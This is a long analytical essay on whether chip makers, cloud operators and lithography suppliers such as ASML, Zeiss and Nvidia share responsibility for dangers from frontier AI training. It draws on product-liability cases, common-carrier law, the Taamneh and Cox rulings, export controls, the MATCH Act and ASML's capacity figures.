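The company best able to find a danger is sometimes not the one best able to prevent it. Fischer describes an air valve that could make a machine move after someone had switched it off. The valve's maker was in the best position to know about this danger, but the machine's builder was in the best position to guard against it. The court let a jury decide whether the valve maker should have warned the builder.

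Splitting the work this way can waste money. In an example that Fischer quotes, finding and reporting a danger costs one company $23, preventing it costs another $25, and the expected cost of the accident is $35. Each company does its duty to avoid the $35 bill, so together they spend $48 to prevent a $35 loss. This objection is weak against checks on frontier training if one accepts the critics' premise, because the expected loss from a catastrophe would far exceed the cost of the checks.

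### Whether the reasons apply to chips

A lab is far better placed than its suppliers to discover what a model can do, and it can stop the training run. If the danger comes from something specific the lab does, such as skipping safety tests, the chip company's position is quite close to the bolt maker's.

But critics of frontier training think it is dangerous even when everyone does the job properly. Their arguments are public, so a supplier can consider them without inspecting a lab's designs. The largest suppliers also can't plead that looking into the danger would cost too much. Fischer approves of decisions that excused the maker of Teflon from researching its safety in medical implants, because the research would probably have cost more than the small sales to implant makers brought in. Nvidia, by contrast, earns much of its income from companies that train models.

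The efficiency argument also depends on the maker of the finished product having to pay for the harm, and so having a reason to be careful. But no lab could pay for a catastrophe. That may justify making suppliers share the liability, so that somebody with money has a reason to press for caution, but a customer's inability to pay doesn't make its supplier more blameworthy.

Courts have made exceptions to the rule. *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article in favor of section 5, lists four situations in which they have traditionally held component suppliers liable:

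- The supplier also designed the final product.
- The component has only one use.
- The component has several uses but is dangerous in most of them.
- The supplier built the component to a specification that it knew was unreasonably dangerous.

HBM comes close to having one use, but the accelerators it goes into do many things besides training frontier models.

The article also considers the objection that section 5 lets suppliers stay willfully ignorant. It replies that the section doesn't protect a supplier that knows much more about a danger than its customer does. This reply is weak for AI, because labs nearly always know more about their models than chip companies do. The exception would therefore rarely remove a chip company's protection, however little the company had tried to find out.

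### The duty to warn in *DeVries*

The component maker's defense is weaker when the product can't work without something dangerous. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), several companies had sold the Navy pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos to work as intended. They delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans developed cancer, and they and their wives sued the manufacturers for failing to warn them.

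The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a manufacturer must warn of the danger from a part added later if its product requires that part, if it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and if it has no reason to think that users will realize this. The appeals court had held that a company could be liable whenever it could foresee that someone would add the asbestos. The Supreme Court thought this too broad, because it is foreseeable that almost any product might be used with a dangerous one. The equipment makers wanted a "bare-metal defense", under which they would never be liable for parts they hadn't made, sold or added, but the Court thought this made liability too narrow. It limited its rule to maritime law, which has traditionally shown special concern for sailors.

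Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, defended the older rule that companies need to warn only about their own products. He wrote that people who buy a butcher's knife expect a warning about knives, but not about undercooked meat. He also predicted arguments over when one product "requires" another.

Applying the rule to accelerators would immediately lead to such an argument, because they are useless without software, but that software needn't be a frontier model. The last condition is a clearer obstacle, because the labs already know about the danger and have warned the public of it. So even if the rule applied on land, a chip company probably wouldn't have a duty to warn a lab.

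But most of the people at risk from a training run are not its users, and a warning wouldn't help them much. The Court assumed that sailors who knew about the asbestos could have worn masks. The public has no equivalent protection against an AI catastrophe, so a chip company couldn't meet a duty to the public by printing a warning on the box. The Court's reason for rejecting the bare-metal defense is more useful to critics of suppliers. If a company knows that its product will be dangerous when used as intended, leaving somebody else to add the dangerous part doesn't excuse it.

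### Google and Character.AI

Section 5 has already come up in a case about AI computing power. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

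At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model while working at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. She also alleged that Google's cloud business supplied accelerators without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway thought Google wouldn't be a component supplier merely because the app used technology Google had made public. But the alleged involvement went well beyond that, and she found it enough to support the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She contrasted this with an earlier case, in which designing car seats together with the carmaker Saturn wasn't enough to make a company responsible for the car.

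This reasoning is weakest on the accelerators. The app couldn't exist without them, but that shows only that it needed computing power, and a power company is just as necessary. Section 5 concerns participation in the design. Conway treated the cloud service, alongside the models, as evidence of Google's involvement, so her ruling doesn't establish that renting out accelerators would be enough by itself.

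Google disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, leaving 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). No trial tested Garcia's allegations about Google. That October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

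If the bankruptcy had come first, Google would have been the obvious company to pursue. The pump makers in *DeVries* were in that position, because the asbestos companies had gone bankrupt and the plaintiffs believed they couldn't sue the Navy. Injured people have good reason to look for a defendant with money, but a supplier's wealth doesn't affect how much it contributed to the harm.

### A standard chip, a co-designed chip and a managed cluster

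Garcia's case combined models, staff and computing power. Most suppliers provide only computing power, and their treatment under section 5 depends on how they provide it. Under the official comments, a seller may be participating substantially if the buyer asks it to design a component specifically for the product, or if it helps decide which component suits the product best. Building to the buyer's specifications doesn't count, and technical advice about the component isn't enough by itself.

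| What the supplier provides | Who decides how it fits into the training system | Substantial participation? |
|---|---|---|
| A standard accelerator | The lab or its cloud operator | No |
| A chip built to the lab's specifications | The lab | No |
| A co-designed chip | The lab and the chip company together | Probably |
| A managed cluster | Often the cloud operator | Yes, if the operator helps to plan the run |

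A company that sells a standard accelerator has a good component defense even if no other company could supply one. Calling a chip "co-designed" doesn't establish how much the supplier contributed to the design. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design its own accelerators and develop them with the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom is participating in the design if its engineers help decide how the chip and the model should be adapted to each other. If they only turn OpenAI's specifications into a working chip, it resembles a builder following instructions. TSMC would keep the defense under this test because it manufactures chips that other companies design.

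The operator of a managed cluster has the weakest defense because it does much more than sell a part. It may choose the accelerators, design the network that connects them, and keep engineers on duty to restart the training run when something fails.

The integration must also cause the defect, so participating in it isn't enough. If a model is dangerous because the lab trained it toward a bad goal, the operator's engineering didn't cause the problem. If the danger comes from sheer capability, which depends partly on the computing power used in training, then connecting 100,000 accelerators to work as one machine does help create it. The strength of the operator's defense therefore depends on what makes frontier models dangerous, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

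A training chip is more like a factory tool than a component of the model, and section 5 is about parts. Komatsu's presses stamped parts for microwave ovens, but nobody would call a press a component of an oven. A model trained on one company's accelerators can later run on another's. The distinction doesn't matter much morally, since a toolmaker can argue, just as a parts maker can, that it did its own job properly and somebody else decided what to do with the result. That argument works best for companies that sell a standard product for many purposes.

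### The common carrier's bargain

A cloud operator that can't pass itself off as a bolt maker might compare itself to a telephone company instead. A common carrier is a business, such as a railroad or a telephone network, that the law obliges to serve anyone who asks and pays, on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. In return, the carrier usually isn't responsible for what its customers do with the service. (It does answer for its own mistakes, and the old common law made carriers pay for nearly all the goods they lost.)

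*Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974) shows how far this protection can go. A man rented telephone equipment that played recorded accusations about a bishop to anyone who called. The bishop complained to the telephone company, which left the equipment connected. New York's highest court held that the company wasn't liable for defamation, even though it knew about the messages.

A company that must serve everyone doesn't choose its customers, so it is unfair to blame it for choosing badly. Legal compulsion lowers the responsibility factor in Lepora and Goodin's formula. The duty to serve everyone also benefits the public, since most people wouldn't want telephone companies to listen to their calls and decide which ones to connect.

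Cloud operators and chip designers aren't common carriers under American law. They may turn customers away for almost any business reason, so they can't claim that the law requires them to serve a customer. They can only argue that they behave like carriers.

### *Taamneh* and *Cox*

The Supreme Court has protected some companies that were free to drop their customers. After a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism, because the companies knew the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It reasoned that aiding a wrong means consciously and culpably taking part in it, whereas the platforms had dealt with the terrorists at arm's length, as they did with everyone else, and had no particular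 connection to the attack.

The justices did not rule out liability for a company that provides its services in an unusual way or sells dangerous goods. They cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company kept selling morphine to a small-town doctor in quantities far beyond any legitimate need. The company was only filling orders, but their size showed that something was wrong. An order for 100,000 connected accelerators similarly leaves little doubt that the buyer plans to train a large model.

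In *Garcia*, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing. She used *Taamneh* to distinguish Google from Twitter, noting allegations that Google's cloud services were available only to highly sophisticated customers and catered to Character.AI's specific needs. The claim required Google to have actually known about the wrongdoing, and Conway thought a jury could infer that knowledge from internal Google research on the dangers of an earlier model.

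*Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, goes further in protecting suppliers. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers who pirated songs. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The Court ruled for Cox. A provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, shown by either inducing the infringement or selling "a service tailored to infringement", according to the test quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*.

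All nine justices agreed on the result, but Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson didn't join the majority's reasoning. Sotomayor's opinion tied the question to aiding and abetting and to *Taamneh*, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*.

A standard accelerator would easily pass the *Cox* test because it has many uses besides frontier training. A cluster built for one lab's training runs is tailored to training, so its operator could be liable if training were illegal. But frontier training is lawful, and both court cases concern help with something already illegal, so suppliers can take from them only an idea of what innocent help looks like.

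As a moral standard, the *Cox* test is too lenient, because complicity in Lepora and Goodin's sense doesn't depend on intent. The law has reason to require intent, because cutting off an internet connection punishes everyone in the household, including people who have never pirated anything and need the internet for school and work. Refusing to build a training cluster doesn't cut anyone off from ordinary life, though it may deprive people of the model's benefits.

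Treating all customers alike is also a weaker excuse than having no choice about them. If a man announces that he will kill his neighbor, a gun shop can't excuse selling him a gun by showing that it would have sold one to anyone. Equal treatment shows that the shop didn't favor him, but the objection is that it knowingly armed him. The excuse is better for a seller that can't tell dangerous customers from the rest, but frontier labs are not hard to recognize.

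### The case for neutral suppliers

Some people want chip and cloud companies to have the legal duties of a carrier. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the AI industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. They argue that governments should regulate the layers dominated by a few companies with the tools long used for railroads and telephones. One such tool is a nondiscrimination rule, which would require a dominant chip or cloud company to offer similar customers similar terms.

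Supporters of the neutral-carrier defense worry mainly about economic power. A cloud operator that trains its own models has an obvious motive to give rival labs worse service, and a chip company can determine which startups survive by choosing who gets chips first. Asking such companies to refuse customers on moral grounds could make this worse. A company could cut off a competitor and call it a safety measure, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. Its executives answer to shareholders, the rejected customer may have no way to appeal, and politicians can apply pressure in private. Companies trusted to stop dangerous training could also stop research they merely dislike.

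These are good reasons to worry about private gatekeepers, but they don't show that suppliers should sell to everyone without conditions. A supplier can treat its customers equally and still restrict how they use its products. It could require every customer above a certain size to provide the same safety evidence, publish the requirement, and let an outside body hear appeals. A rival lab could then see whether the supplier applied the rule to its own models.

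American railroads have to act as neutral carriers even for chlorine, a gas that can poison a neighborhood if a tank car ruptures. In 2009 Union Pacific tried to avoid some long chlorine shipments, and the federal regulator ruled that it had to quote a price for them. The government also regulates the tank cars and the routes. A railroad that follows those rules can fairly say that the public, through its government, decided that the chlorine should travel and how. A cloud operator can't say this about a training run if accepting all paying customers was its own choice.

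### Amazon and Parler

Cloud operators do turn customers away. In January 2021, days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Amazon said that Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, and a federal judge declined to order Amazon to take it back. Parler returned about five weeks later with another host, so by the measure of expected delay, Amazon's refusal delayed it by roughly 0.1 years. People disagreed about whether Amazon had acted responsibly or had shown that it held too much power over speech, but both sides could agree that it had a choice.

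Refusing one customer on moral grounds should not make a company answerable for all the customers it keeps. A New York court applied similar reasoning to a website in 1995, when it held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened what users wrote. The ruling made it safer for a service not to screen at all. Congress reversed it the next year with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which lets online services remove some material without becoming liable for the rest. A rule that punished Amazon for refusing Parler would likewise encourage other cloud operators never to refuse anyone.

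Picking customers therefore doesn't make a company guilty of what the remaining customers do, but it does show that the company had a choice. A competitor that was equally free to refuse customers and never did had the same choice. Both companies have to defend serving a lab by what they knew, how much they contributed and what refusing would have achieved. Suppliers also differ in how closely they resemble a neutral carrier. An electric utility with a legal duty to serve is close to one, while Nvidia, which decides who gets scarce chips, is about as far from one as a seller can be.

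If Narechania and Sitaraman's proposals became law, cloud and chip companies would have a better excuse than they do now, and more of the responsibility would fall on the legislators and regulators who set the terms of service. A company that had lobbied against safety conditions in those terms would still be responsible for that lobbying.

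## Asking whether export controls replace a supplier's own duties

Export controls require a company to get government permission, usually a license, before it sends certain goods abroad. ASML and Nvidia both need licenses for some of their sales. Each could argue that officials have already decided who may buy, so the company has nothing left to decide. This argument is stronger than a cloud operator's claim to be neutral, because a public authority has reviewed some of the sales. How far that review excuses a supplier depends on what the authority was checking for.

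### The controls in late 2026

The Netherlands requires a license to export ASML's most advanced machines, whatever the destination. In written answers to parliament, the trade minister explained that officials assess each application for the risk of unwanted end use, based on the goods, the buyer and the declared use (Tweede Kamer, 2024, *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)*). ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Since 2023 the Dutch government has also limited exports of some older DUV machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

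The MATCH Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in April 2026, would go much further. It would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China, as van Gerven (2026) reported in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. It would also restrict the servicing of machines already there. US allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. Congress expects to vote in mid-December. The bill's supporters have tied it to the annual defense budget, and Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) puts the chance of rejection at almost nil as long as the two stay tied. If the bill passes, the White House could still choose how strictly to enforce it, as Reiners (2026) notes in *New US Chip Controls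 Squeeze Europe*.

The Dutch government shares the general worry about uncontrolled exports of chip technology. It objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders, which the foreign ministry called "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the bill passes, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, citing Reuters). By December 5, Prime Minister Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*).

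ASML also opposes the bill, which puts up to $9 billion of its sales at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its public objection, that the bill would speed up Chinese rivals, doesn't address whether advanced AI is dangerous.

The United States requires a license to sell advanced accelerators to China, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that this applies to any buyer whose ultimate parent company is based there, wherever the buyer is located (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). In November the department also restricted sales to data centers in other countries, which Chinese companies had been using to get remote access to chips they couldn't buy (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Yet the department still approves some sales to China of the H200, an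 older but powerful Nvidia accelerator. Sjoerdsma complained that it "doesn't add up" for the United States to allow such sales while demanding tighter controls from its allies.

### Leaving the decision to governments

Some people would say that a supplier's only duty is to obey export controls. If a chip company such as Nvidia drew up its own list of acceptable countries, it would be conducting foreign policy without having been elected, and voters couldn't remove its board for bad decisions as they can remove a government. Officials also have intelligence reports and can compare applications from many companies, so they may spot a military buyer that looks harmless to each seller. And a legal ban binds many sellers at once, whereas a company that refuses a customer by itself may only pass the order to a competitor.

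On this view, a supplier can rely on export controls much as a pharmacist relies on a doctor's diagnosis. Most people wouldn't want every pharmacist to repeat the diagnosis. But pharmacists can rely on it only because a doctor examined the patient, and they should still query a prescription for ten times the normal dose.

A supplier sometimes knows more than officials do. Nvidia, for example, knows more than a government about how many accelerators a large training run takes, although the government probably knows more about China's armed forces. Dutch officials start from the end use that the applicant declares, so a supplier that tells them little can't defend itself by saying that they knew best. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that US chip controls rest on the assumption that somebody can check who is using the chips after the sale, and for what,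 but provide no means of checking.

Officials may also be under pressure to approve licenses. The head of the US licensing bureau pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. This gives a company less reason to treat a license as the result of careful study. The article doesn't show that any license was a mistake, since a slow office can speed up without approving sales it should refuse.

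### Treating the law as a minimum

The official commentary on Principle 11 of the UN *Guiding Principles*, by contrast, says that a company's responsibility to respect human rights exists "over and above compliance with national laws". The principles aren't binding, but a good argument supports them. A license lifts a ban on selling but doesn't require anyone to sell. A company that gets one still has to weigh the reasons for and against selling, as it would if the ban had never existed.

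Lawmakers also write rules slowly, by compromise, and for whole classes of goods, so lawful trade can be seriously wrong. British merchants could legally equip slave ships until 1807, and few people now would accept its legality as a defense.

This view doesn't tell a company where to stop. If every license were only a starting point, ASML might have to repeat the government's security review with worse information, and the companies that cared least would win the orders. The view is more plausible if a company may defer to officials on the questions they examined but must use its own judgment on the rest. ASML could then rely on a ruling about China's army without running its own intelligence service, but it couldn't assume that the ruling settled other questions.

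### When a company cannot do both

A third view holds that the law can stop a company from doing what it thinks right, or push it into doing what it thinks wrong. The MATCH Act's limits on servicing are an example. ASML has contracts to maintain machines it has already sold in China, and Dutch law may allow it to honor them. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), a member of parliament asked whether the bill amounted to forced breach of contract. Sjoerdsma replied that companies might need a license even to maintain existing machines and that officials would presume refusal, but that much depended on how Washington wrote the detailed rules.

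The conflict could get worse. EU law already bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU did the same for the MATCH Act, ASML would have to break one law or the other. Reiners also thinks China might retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing its customers' machines.

Governments sometimes compel sales too. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill certain orders ahead of others, and a chip company could receive such an order for a project it thought reckless. Principle 23 of the *Guiding Principles* advises companies facing conflicting demands to honor human rights as far as they can. That advice is sensible, but companies must still judge for themselves how much they can do.

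Coercion reduces a supplier's responsibility only for the coerced act. If American law stopped ASML from repairing a machine in Shanghai, ASML would bear little blame for breaking the contract. But it would still choose whether to sell the next machine to TSMC. Export controls forbid sales, and none of the controls described here forces ASML or Nvidia to supply anyone. So the conflict view can explain why a supplier abandoned a Chinese customer, but not why it served an American lab. Political pressure without a legal order may also be an excuse, in proportion to the harm the supplier would have suffered by resisting.

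### The customers the controls leave alone

Export controls mostly don't address the danger in question when it comes from frontier training, although all three views assume they do. Nvidia needs no export license to sell 100,000 accelerators to a lab in California for a data center in Texas, because nothing leaves the country. Most of ASML's sales are to customers outside China, and the MATCH Act would affect almost none of those sales.

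ASML's sales to TSMC are a harder case, because the Dutch rule applies to every destination and an official does have to approve them. But Dutch controls on dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, are meant to prevent other dangers. A government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2022) gives the spread of weapons of mass destruction, conventional military use and human rights violations as examples. One could stretch the last of these to cover an AI catastrophe that begins at an American lab, but there is no sign that Dutch officials read it that way. Their approval of a sale therefore doesn't show that they have considered that risk.

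Some American supporters of the controls want domestic labs to train more capable models. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement of its vote, described the export measures as a way to keep the United States ahead in the "AI Arms Race". *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, likewise describes the controls as a tool to slow China's progress in AI and preserve an American and allied lead, beyond the stated concerns about military use. There may be good reasons to want that lead, but a policy meant to help American labs win a race is poor evidence that anyone has checked whether the race is safe.

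Someone who would leave the decision to governments could reply that politicians know American labs train frontier models and, by not restricting chip sales to them, have arguably decided to allow it. Politicians have even considered the matter and pulled back. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that required developers of very large models, and cloud operators with very large clusters, to report to the government.

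This reply has some force, because people with democratic authority made a deliberate decision not to regulate, but that decision doesn't amount to approval. Legislatures leave many things legal because they can't agree or because a ban would be hard to enforce. Adultery, for example, is legal in most countries, but no one takes that to mean their parliaments recommend it. Revoking the reporting rule also deprived the government of some of the facts it would have needed to judge the danger.

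### The exclusion in EU law

One part of European law comes close to the first view. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires very large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations and in parts of their supply chains. On the sales side, it covers business partners that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf, but it excludes weapons and products under EU dual-use controls once the authorities have approved their export. This exclusion appears to remain in place after the amendments of early 2026, which limited the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover and postponed its application to 2029.

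The exclusion shows only that lawmakers didn't want a company to check its distributors again after officials had approved the export. It doesn't prove that a license ends ASML's duties, though ASML could cite it as proof. A sale inside the EU needs no export license, so it doesn't trigger the exclusion.

Repealing the exclusion also wouldn't give ASML a new legal duty to ask which labs end up with chips made with its machines. TSMC buys the machines to print chips and doesn't distribute them on ASML's behalf, and the directive's sales-side rules don't cover what a customer does with its own purchase. Under the broader *Guiding Principles*, companies should try to prevent harms directly linked to their products through business relationships, with no exception for licensed goods.

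### When a supplier can rely on a license

A license can settle a question about a risk for a supplier if the authority considered that risk, had the facts it needed to judge it, and was free to refuse. Approval doesn't address a risk that officials never considered. If they lacked the facts, they could only guess at the risk, and if they couldn't refuse, their approval doesn't show that they found it acceptable.

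| Sale | Did officials consider the risk from frontier training? | Did they have the facts? | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML machine to TSMC | Apparently not | The factory and declared use, but not which chips the machine will print | Yes |
| Nvidia H200s to a Chinese company | Only as part of a rivalry with China | Declared use, with no built-in check after the sale | Yes, though reportedly under pressure to approve quickly |
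| Nvidia accelerators to an American lab in the US | No export review takes place | No | No |

None of these sales passes. The H200 sale comes closest because officials do consider what China might do with the chips. Nvidia can reasonably defer to them on the military danger if it has told them what it knows, but not on whether training frontier models is acceptable at all.

A supplier can't rely on an export decision if it withheld relevant facts from the officials who made it, or if it lobbied to keep a danger out of the rules. A company that only gave technical advice can still rely on the decision. The Dutch government says it consults the industry intensively when it makes export policy.

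A regulator could give suppliers a much better excuse than they have now. Suppose it examined the safety case for each large training run, inspected the cluster, and turned some labs down. A cloud operator that gave this regulator full information could fairly rely on its judgment that an approved run was safe, unless the operator later learned something the regulator didn't know.

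## Assessing ASML and TSMC

ASML and TSMC are the hardest major suppliers to replace, and both are far removed from a lab's decision to train a model. Neither can claim that a public authority has examined the danger of frontier training and approved its sales, so each has to justify its sales itself.

### How an EUV machine works

Chipmakers build a chip in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern from a plate called a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. ASML explains the limits of its machines with a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

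CD = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers other details of the optics and the process. If k₁ is 0.3 throughout, the best DUV machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an NA of 1.35, can print features of about 43 nanometers. A standard EUV machine, at 13.5 nanometers and 0.33, gets down to about 12, and the newest kind, with an NA of 0.55, to about 7. (These are real measurements, unlike the "5 nanometers" in the name of a chip generation.)

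Light of such a short wavelength is hard to produce. The machine shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a chamber, and a powerful laser turns each one into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the whole process takes place in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors have to be so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be about a tenth of a millimeter high.

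The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, cites an estimate that ASML spent $9 billion and 17 years developing EUV. A newcomer would have to repeat much of that work without ASML's parts makers, and then persuade chipmakers to trust their production to an untested machine.

### Zeiss and the companies behind ASML

All the optics in ASML's lithography machines come from the German company Carl Zeiss. ASML has warned investors that it couldn't carry on its business if Zeiss failed to keep up production. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that hits tin to produce EUV light. If ASML is essential because replacing it would take years, then so are Zeiss and Trumpf. Chipmakers also need inspection machines from Lasertec of Japan to check their EUV masks.

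It is hard to see where moral responsibility stops along the supply chain. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, and those suppliers have suppliers. The chain could also be extended to the people who taught optics to Zeiss's engineers.

Most of these contributors can be set aside because ASML could replace them fairly quickly, as it could a maker of steel frames. A few are hard to replace, so essentiality gives no reason to blame ASML and ignore them. A refusal by Zeiss would delay new EUV machines about as long as a refusal by ASML. Zeiss is one company further from the lab, but it knows almost as much about end use because its EUV mirrors go into only one kind of machine. It can put pressure only on ASML, which partly owns its chip-optics business. Zeiss therefore deserves nearly the same assessment as ASML, and probably gets less attention because its name isn't on the machine.

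The optics teacher is different because the teaching happened long ago, the students could have gone into any number of jobs, and the teacher can't take it back. Roughly, then, a company isn't among the responsible suppliers if it is easy to replace, or if it can't foresee or influence what its work leads to. This boundary isn't sharp, but it keeps the number of responsible suppliers small.

A supplier can also be essential without limiting production. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that Zeiss was not limiting ASML's output, according to *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

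### ASML's orders and the part AI plays in them

In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028:

65 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 110

By October it was considering perhaps a dozen more than that, and Fouquet admitted that supply would still fall short of demand in both years. Sirois (2026), in *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly*, describes the machines as sold out through 2028. Each one costs about $200 million. When ASML published its 2025 results, its backlog for all products was €38.8 billion, more than the €32.7 billion it had sold that year. The orders are fairly firm because customers make down payments that the finance chief, Roger Dassen, called "enough to hurt" if they cancel.

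ASML's buyers include TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, Intel and Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, according to KSL's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*.

In its July results, ASML said AI was driving demand for advanced processors and memory but gave no percentage. In ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, Dassen attributed that year's 15.6 percent sales growth to AI and to a rising number of customers profiting from it. Fouquet wrote in the same report that ASML had at first expected AI to raise demand from only some of its customers, but by the end of the year it saw this effect across most of them.

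Even if the missing percentage were known, it would be easy to misread, because AI can account for a small share of chip production but a large share of its growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's factories make 100 units of advanced chips this year, 12 of them for AI, and 120 units next year, 30 of them for AI. AI would then account for a quarter of next year's production but 18 of the 20 extra units, or 90 percent of the growth. If ASML's executives are right about why orders are growing, the machines it is adding capacity to build are far more closely tied to AI than the average machine already in use. ASML can plausibly say that its existing machines mostly serve other purposes, but it would be harder to say the same about its expansion.

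The shortage also limits what a refusal would achieve. While chipmakers are waiting for machines, one that ASML won't sell to TSMC goes to Samsung or Micron, and the world makes about as many chips as before. To reduce the total, ASML would have to build fewer machines or attach the same condition to all of them. It already considers all its customers when it takes orders, though only to be fair between them, regardless of what chips they make. Dassen said it was holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 so that it wouldn't have to turn away customers who hadn't ordered yet.

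### What ASML can do after a sale

In the second quarter of 2026, service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in sales, or about 30 percent. This work includes repairs and upgrades that let existing machines print more wafers. In 2025 ASML upgraded machines of its latest standard model in customers' factories to their full speed of 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than the previous model. Dassen has named upgrades as one way to ease the shortage.

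An upgrade is a new act, so ASML can't excuse it by pointing to what it didn't know when it first delivered the machine.

ASML could also stop helping after it has sold a machine. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML was able to disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, and that the machines need so much upkeep that they would soon fail without its spare parts. Few sellers have that much power over goods they have already delivered. However, ASML can't use this power to stop only AI chips, because the same machine may print both accelerators and phone processors.

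Contract terms could be more selective. As a condition of future sales, ASML could require chipmakers to report how many large accelerators they print, or to refuse to print them for designers who sell to labs without an outside safety review. TSMC could comply, since it knows which designs it prints. It would surely resist, and it has some power as ASML's largest customer. But ASML is in an unusually good position to ask for these terms, because demand will exceed supply until at least 2028.

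### Whether ASML is the best place to slow AI

Yglesias argued in September 2022 that governments could regulate AI through ASML. The founders of some leading labs thought AI might cause human extinction, yet they didn't take precautions as strict as those around nuclear weapons, because a less careful competitor might then overtake them. Regulation is the usual remedy for such a race, but regulating every AI researcher in the world is impossible. Yglesias noticed that they all use chips from factories that depend on one Dutch company, ASML. He thought China could survive being cut off from TSMC because it has its own factories and designers, but it had no source of EUV machines other than ASML.

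The idea has attractions for anyone who thinks frontier training is wrong. There is only one company to deal with, its product is too large to hide easily, and a real substitute is probably about a decade away.

AI labs might be the last to feel a chip shortage. Suppose production of advanced processors, of which AI takes about 12 percent by Epoch AI's estimate, fell from 100 units to 70. If the buyers of AI chips outbid everyone else, they would still get their 12 units, while all other users would drop from 88 to 58, a loss of about a third. If ASML stopped selling new machines but kept the old ones running, AI chip production could grow for years by displacing other chips. If it doubled every year, it would take three years to go from 12 units to 96, nearly the factories' full output.

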